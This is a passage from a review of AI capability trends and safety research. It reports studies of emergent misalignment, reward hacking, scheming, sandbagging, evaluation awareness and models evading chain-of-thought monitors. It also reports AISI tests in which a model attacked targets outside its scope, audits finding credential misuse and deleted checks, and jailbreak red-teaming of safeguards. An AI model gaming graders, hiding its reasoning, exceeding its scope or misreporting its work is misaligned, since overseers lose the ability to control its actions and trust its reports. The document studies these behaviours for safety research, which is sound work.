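METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months. The table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters, starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

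| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon in February 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 39 hours | 8 months of work |
| 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours | 25 years of work |
| 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours | More than 500 years of work |

The last column is arithmetic and should not be read as a forecast. Exponential growth eventually slows, but METR found no sign of a slowdown that it could use to estimate when. It notes that when researchers fit an S-shaped curve to early data alone, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where growth will level off.

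The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and statistical method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made most of the easier increase during 2024, which may make a doubling time calculated from 2024 onwards look shorter.

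In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out from the data that METR had used stronger professionals on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph shows little of substance because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is too small and biased.

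### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To estimate an agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its abilities. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the apparent acceleration was statistical noise.

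Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay people to spend days on them. It had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

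The update also included tasks that software cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers cannot use software to mark such work in training either, so progress on the main graph may be a weak guide to progress on these tasks.

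### Forecasts set against results

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a forecast that shows how hard such predictions are to score. The leading horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and she published a correction titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is at the upper end of her range. However, METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the forecast and the result use different measures.

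Experts have also underestimated progress on ordinary benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and experienced forecasters, asked a panel what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, AI models would solve. The panel forecast 14%, and models reached 33%, although the comparison is rough because the problem sets differed.

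Forecasts have also overestimated progress, though a single forecast can be too optimistic about one measure and too cautious about another. Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, had models completing months-long software tasks by late 2026, far beyond METR's figure of a working week. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the same scenario.

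### A steady index and messier work

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen by a steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Naam notes that among the models METR tested, each five-point rise on the index went with about one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every four months, so the two measures largely show the same trend on different scales. The index's steady rise is evidence against a recent acceleration among public models, but it is compatible with very fast growth in the length of tasks they can do.

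Companies' internal models may have followed a different trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

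Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that some of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who found that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the gain.

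Company records of ordinary work show lower AI ability than benchmarks do. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from Epoch's index give tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured, because an employee who knows a project may need a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers take. The rest may reflect unclear instructions, broken tools and incompletely specified goals.

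OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also shows rapid improvement from that lower level. The estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

Projections to 2030 therefore vary widely. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Naam reads the company data as evidence for much slower progress.

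### The average trend and the dangerous ability

Even a perfect forecast of average capability would give a safety team little idea of which dangerous abilities to expect, because the average can rise smoothly while the abilities that make it up appear at very different times. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. Someone with the benchmark data of 2013 might have predicted speech recognition scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

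Similar differences exist within one company's research. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

An attacker may also be able to use an agent that succeeds less than half the time. If b is 1 in METR's formula, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 5% chance at a 38-hour task. Sixty independent attempts would then give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is enough for an attacker who can easily check whether a break-in has worked. But METR finds many tasks that an agent fails every time, and a developer can't identify them from the 50% horizon alone.

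One ability that directly affects safeguards arrived years earlier than forecast. Chain-of-thought monitoring works best when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so researchers measure how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. One group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and the group expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon for Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit of eight minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

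Some safety assessments depend on such trends continuing. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it also judged the risks from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, mainly by extrapolating the trend in capabilities. METR said this part of the assessment held only "absent a trend break".

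## Experiments and pre-release tests on how trained models behave

Developers cannot predict all of a new model's abilities and habits, so they test its behaviour after training. Researchers also run controlled experiments in which they change one part of a model's training and compare the result with the original. In several of these experiments, a narrow change altered behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas.

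### Narrow training with wide effects

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example a user asked for help with a program and got code with a security hole and no warning about it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

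The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% does not mean that a fifth of ordinary conversations would go wrong. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write similar code but did not become broadly misaligned. Training on such code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and it also mattered whether the answers harmed a user who had not asked for insecure code.

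One explanation, from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and training on secretly harmful answers strengthens an unpleasant one. The model then answers questions about other subjects in that character too.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The training shifted this activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which helps explain why the behaviour spread. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Developers might one day use this activity as an early warning. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, but found none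 that kept the model clearly better aligned while it learned the narrow task equally well.

Training can accidentally reward cheating. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program does not work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent, so testing only chats would have missed the problem.

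MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could remedy the wider misalignment by preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the last method, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment disappeared, much as it had when Betley's users openly asked for insecure code. Because the researchers had given the model information on how to cheat, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would cause such misalignment.

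The change in training can be much more innocent. The study of warm-sounding models that Bengio and colleagues cite is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers had a model rewrite answers to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a close friend, then trained other models on the results. They told it to preserve every factual detail and keep the technical content accurate. The warmer models still made the additional errors described earlier, and they were especially likely to agree with a false belief when the user sounded sad. Standard benchmarks would not have given a developer a reason to delay the release.

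### Training against covert actions

Developers can also train a model to remove a known fault. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers did not think current models could scheme in the full sense, so they measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

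The researchers wrote a set of principles, including a ban on covert actions, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about these principles before acting. The training included examples of harmless requests so that the models would not become too cautious to help. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the researchers then ran 26 tests in more than 180 simulated environments, many of them unlike anything in the training.

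| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Written reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

One round of training made covert actions about thirty times rarer, which is a large effect. The tests put models under pressure to behave badly, so the 0.4% rate does not show how often o3 would act covertly in everyday work.

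In some of the remaining cases, the model ignored the principles, and in others it discussed them correctly but still acted covertly. In a few, it invented principles or misquoted the real ones to justify what it did.

The improvement was also less durable than it looks in the table. The researchers trained one model to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The sabotage stopped in normal tests but came back when they used adversarial prompts. In another experiment, they trained a model against covert actions and then trained it further for performance alone. Covert actions became more common again, and the model referred to the principles less often.

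### Evaluation awareness

Some of the apparent improvement may have come from models behaving better because they recognised that they were being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness (second row of the table). Covert actions increased when the researchers edited the models' reasoning to remove statements that the models were in a test, and decreased when the researchers added such statements.

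By a rough calculation, the test awareness that models put in writing can explain only part of the fall in covert actions. For o3, covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while mentions of being tested rose by only 2.2 points. Even if every additional mention had prevented one covert action, most of the fall would need another explanation. For o4-mini, the figures are 8.4 and 4.6 points, so awareness could account for more than half of the fall. The calculation leaves out cases where a model recognises a test without writing it down.

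Evaluation awareness can also grow without any safety training. In a separate experimental run, Apollo and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of a model that was learning to solve harder problems by trial and error. Mentions of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched their files for the program that would grade them and reasoned about what the grader wanted. According to a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the run was part of o3's training before its safety training. The finished o3 reasoned less about rewards than the late version from the run, which the commenter thought was probably because of the later safety training.

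In March 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found the same growth in reasoning about grading and oversight, which they call "metagaming", in o3 and newer models across many kinds of task. They consider it useful to a model in many settings, which would explain why training encourages it. A reply in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* points out that the researchers found no sign of the unpleasant character linked to emergent misalignment, and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare. A model can therefore think a great deal about its grader without being hostile. The concern is that it would need the same kind of reasoning to get round monitoring.

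Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 give separate evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The researchers suppressed an internal pattern that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. According to Longterm Wiki, the model's mentions of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The model still behaved well in most cases, but the original score of zero had been too favourable.

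Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers a study by Needham and colleagues, who gave models and people a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later models have become more aware of being tested. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos mentioned it more often than earlier Claude models did.

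OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily. More capable models notice artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, so the developer has to keep rebuilding its tests.

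Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found in November 2026 that six models behaved worse in a test than in real use, whereas people usually worry about the reverse, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They tested whether the models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

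The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. If the result holds, developers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the test score suggests.

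A model's awareness that it is being tested also affects tests of dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to evaluation results. These tests understate a model's abilities if it deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. The company also considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect.

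### Reading a model's reasoning

Researchers got most of these figures from chain-of-thought monitoring, by counting the cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested. The method fails if a model can omit revealing information from its written reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published tests in which they told 13 models to change how they reasoned while solving a problem, for example by avoiding certain words or adding a phrase. In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam reports success rates from 0.1% to about 15.4%. These early results were reassuring because models that could not follow open instructions about their reasoning seemed unlikely to manipulate it in secret.

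Test results for GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance six months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed and did not show that it tries to evade monitors on its own.

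OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text and concluded that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the earlier estimate of Astra's time horizon without written reasoning suggests that such tasks can be long enough for sabotage to matter.

The decline continued with the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to become nearly useless in the cases that matter most, but he accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

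Developers can damage this safeguard by accident. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good without changing what it does. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to recognise tests without mentioning it. Fewer written mentions of testing could then mean that awareness had become harder to see. Business Standard relays an Axios report that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. The claim comes from unnamed sources and without data, so it adds little to OpenAI's published results.

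### Conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra

Astra behaved better than Sol by OpenAI's measurements, although it was harder to monitor. The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a comparison in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

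The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different result. It gave a pre-release version of Astra a hacking task in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Socket adds that Astra created fake identities and tried to attack the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

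The two results are compatible because the tests placed the models in different situations. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes AISI's environment as similar to those behind the summer's incidents, so AISI's test is relevant to a kind of failure that has already happened. But it does not show that 29.2% of Astra's hacking tasks in real use would lead to such an attack. The public version has the filters that AISI turned off, and most users give it other kinds of work.

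AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so if two models were equally willing to attack, the more skilled one would score higher. Some of the increase from Sol's 6.3% to Astra's 29.2% may come from Astra finishing attacks that Sol would have started but failed to complete. The distinction between willingness and skill hardly matters to someone whose software is under attack, but it matters to a developer, because training that makes a model less willing to leave its assigned scope would not remove its skill.

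*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to OpenAI's broader claim that Astra is better aligned, arguing that counting flags in everyday tasks cannot support a general conclusion about a model's alignment. The objection is fair for rare, high-stakes situations, but halving the number of serious flags in ordinary work is still useful to people who rely on the model for that work.

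Tests have also influenced a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Finding a fault and giving up a planned product is better evidence of a working safety process than a clean test record would be. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

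### Automated work on known failures

AI systems can also speed up the search for remedies. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a study in which Claude worked as an automated alignment researcher on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Claude repeatedly devised a training method, applied it to a model and used the test results to improve the method. It found a fix for all ten failures without reducing the models' other abilities.

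The study measured each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score. On deception, Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap, and ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. For example, a model that originally scored 60% would score 94% with Claude's method and 68% with the researchers' ideas.

Repeatedly trying to improve one score can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Anthropic checked for this by testing the best methods on tests that Claude had not used in its experiments and with Petri, a program that simulates long conversations with an adversary. The methods still worked in both checks, and on models more than four times larger than those in Claude's experiments.

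This is strong evidence that developers can reduce failures they have already identified, and do so faster than before. But they first need a test that detects the failure, and nobody had one for emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found it by accident. Scores may also have improved partly because models got better at recognizing tests, as with the anti-scheming training, and the headline results do not separate this effect from a real reduction in failures.

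Independent tests suggest that some companies have already greatly reduced reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large suggest that better methods exist and that some developers do not yet use them effectively.

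### Predicting behaviour in real use

A laboratory test can show that a model is capable of a failure and can compare two models under the same conditions. To estimate how often the failure will happen in real use, a developer needs a sample that resembles real use. OpenAI tries to obtain one by generating a new model's responses to anonymised past conversations before release.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares estimates from the simulation with what happened after release. Estimates are hardest to get right when a type of misbehaviour becomes much more or less common from one model to the next. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a better estimate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. It also gave better estimates than OpenAI's set of especially challenging prompts in all four cases where the researchers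 could compare them. The new models mentioned being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use, which removes much of the distortion found in ordinary tests.

These numbers are small, but the method has a clear advantage over invented scenarios because real users wrote the requests. However, past conversations cannot include uses that only a more capable model makes possible, and a replay can still miss rare failures. To test an agent, the developer must also simulate the replies from its tools, and OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in them.

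OpenAI therefore also runs adversarial audits, in which other AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that in these audits, models used other people's credentials to finish a task, deleted checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. The audits can uncover behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary use. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* notes that they cannot be used to estimate how common the behaviour is, because the auditors look for failures. OpenAI adds that the evidence that justified trust in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

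An audit can also miss a serious problem. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic found that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It could not identify a single root cause, though it found that the biased reasoning involved was less common in its newer models. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside the permitted targets.

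## Tests of safeguards against deliberate misuse

Pre-release audits check for things a model does wrong without anyone asking, whereas in deliberate misuse, someone wants the harmful answer and keeps trying to get it. Testers therefore test safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, so an answer about one step helps an attacker only a little, but a universal jailbreak can help with most of them.

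### How testers measure a safeguard

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful answer. It depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over a conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.19% of the time on single messages and 11.16% in conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 2.74% of the time on single messages and 24.68% in conversations. Three Amazon models did better in conversations. Turning on one Grok model's reasoning mode cut its failure rate in conversations by about 45 percentage points, but people who use the model through another company's product may not know whether that mode is on.

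Easy tests can also hide large differences between models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark for six companies' models, all since replaced. Every model scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on one set of plainly unsafe requests, but scores on HarmBench, a harder set, ranged from 0.98 for GPT-5 to 0.40 for Grok-4.

Testers can instead measure how many expert hours or how much money it takes to find an attack that works reliably. This is often more informative because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness.

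The remaining two measures are how often a safeguard refuses harmless requests and how much computing power it uses. Testers count these refusals because a filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero. If the computing power a filter needs makes each answer much more expensive, the company has a reason to protect fewer of its products.

### Expert time and the public contest

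The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best-known results on how much time experts need to break safeguards. The institute's staff pose as attackers, with the cooperation of the leading companies. By the time of the report, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

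The effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply in at least one case. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But the comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it shows how much a determined company can achieve but is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. AISI also warns that a model's compliance does not show that a novice could use the answer.

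The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Gray Swan also studied attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a public contest in which participants successfully attacked AI agents more than 60,000 times. That total depends partly on how many people took part and how often they tried, so it is a poor measure of how weak the agents were. AISI researchers also compared models and found that scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to a selection of these attacks. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the monitoring software around it is less capable than the model.

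AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. Companies can therefore strengthen their safeguards considerably, but a more intelligent model will not necessarily be harder to misuse.

### Anthropic's filters in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on one such effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that reads the user's message and one that reads the model's answer as the model writes it. The researchers wrote a list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, the "constitution", and used it to generate artificial examples for training the filters. When a new threat appears, they can extend the list and retrain the filters.

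This first system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. At that rate, a product that handles a billion requests a day would refuse 3.8 million of them, most of them probably made for harmless reasons.

After further testing exposed weaknesses in the original design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried a single filter that reads the question and the answer together. They then reduced the compute required by having a lightweight filter screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. The first filter can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

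Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
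|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter second | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty programme |

The universal attacks on the 2025 design took 27 hours to find on average, and the one against the single filter took 100 hours. The vulnerability rate also fell by half, but this is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the single filter had been no better than the old design, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The third system's result also suggests an improvement, which makes a real one more likely.

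That third system also shows how much a result depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final version adds a "linear probe", a simple calculation on the internal activity the model already produces while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra computation. The probe screens every exchange, and suspicious ones go to a second check that combines the probe with a separate filter. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version without finding an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. When the researchers ran this version on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At a billion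 requests a day, that would be 500,000 refusals instead of 3.8 million.

The final version also needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single filter, which needed about 50% more than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design added 23% to the computing power needed to run a model, the final version adds roughly 1%. Stronger protection therefore did not require more wrongful refusals or more computing power, which removes two of the excuses a company might have for leaving out such filters. However, the researchers all worked at Anthropic, and the tests covered only one group of subjects.

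A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two jailbreaks that had got past the older filters, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong may gain little from them. But the loss varied so much between the two jailbreaks that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

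### The gap between companies

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, compared four companies' safeguards in July 2026 by running the same attacks on each. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways chosen by experts. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

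| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of defeating Grok 4.5's safeguards at $24 for cyberattacks alone. That sum covers a search for a way past them using FAR.AI's own software, so an attacker without it would first have to build something similar.

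By the rule of three, no success in 1,000 random combinations implies, at 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of all possible combinations work. This limit doesn't cover attacks outside the collection, and FAR.AI deliberately left out those that adapt to the model under attack. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's zeros are therefore compatible with AISI's success against every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

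Experts found far more jailbreaks than random search did, but the two methods tended to succeed in the same places. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models and the five areas. A developer could therefore have found most of these weaknesses with an inexpensive automated search. Timm and colleagues add that other companies already defend against these weaknesses in released products, and they turned those defences into a minimum standard. A model can meet this standard and still be insecure.

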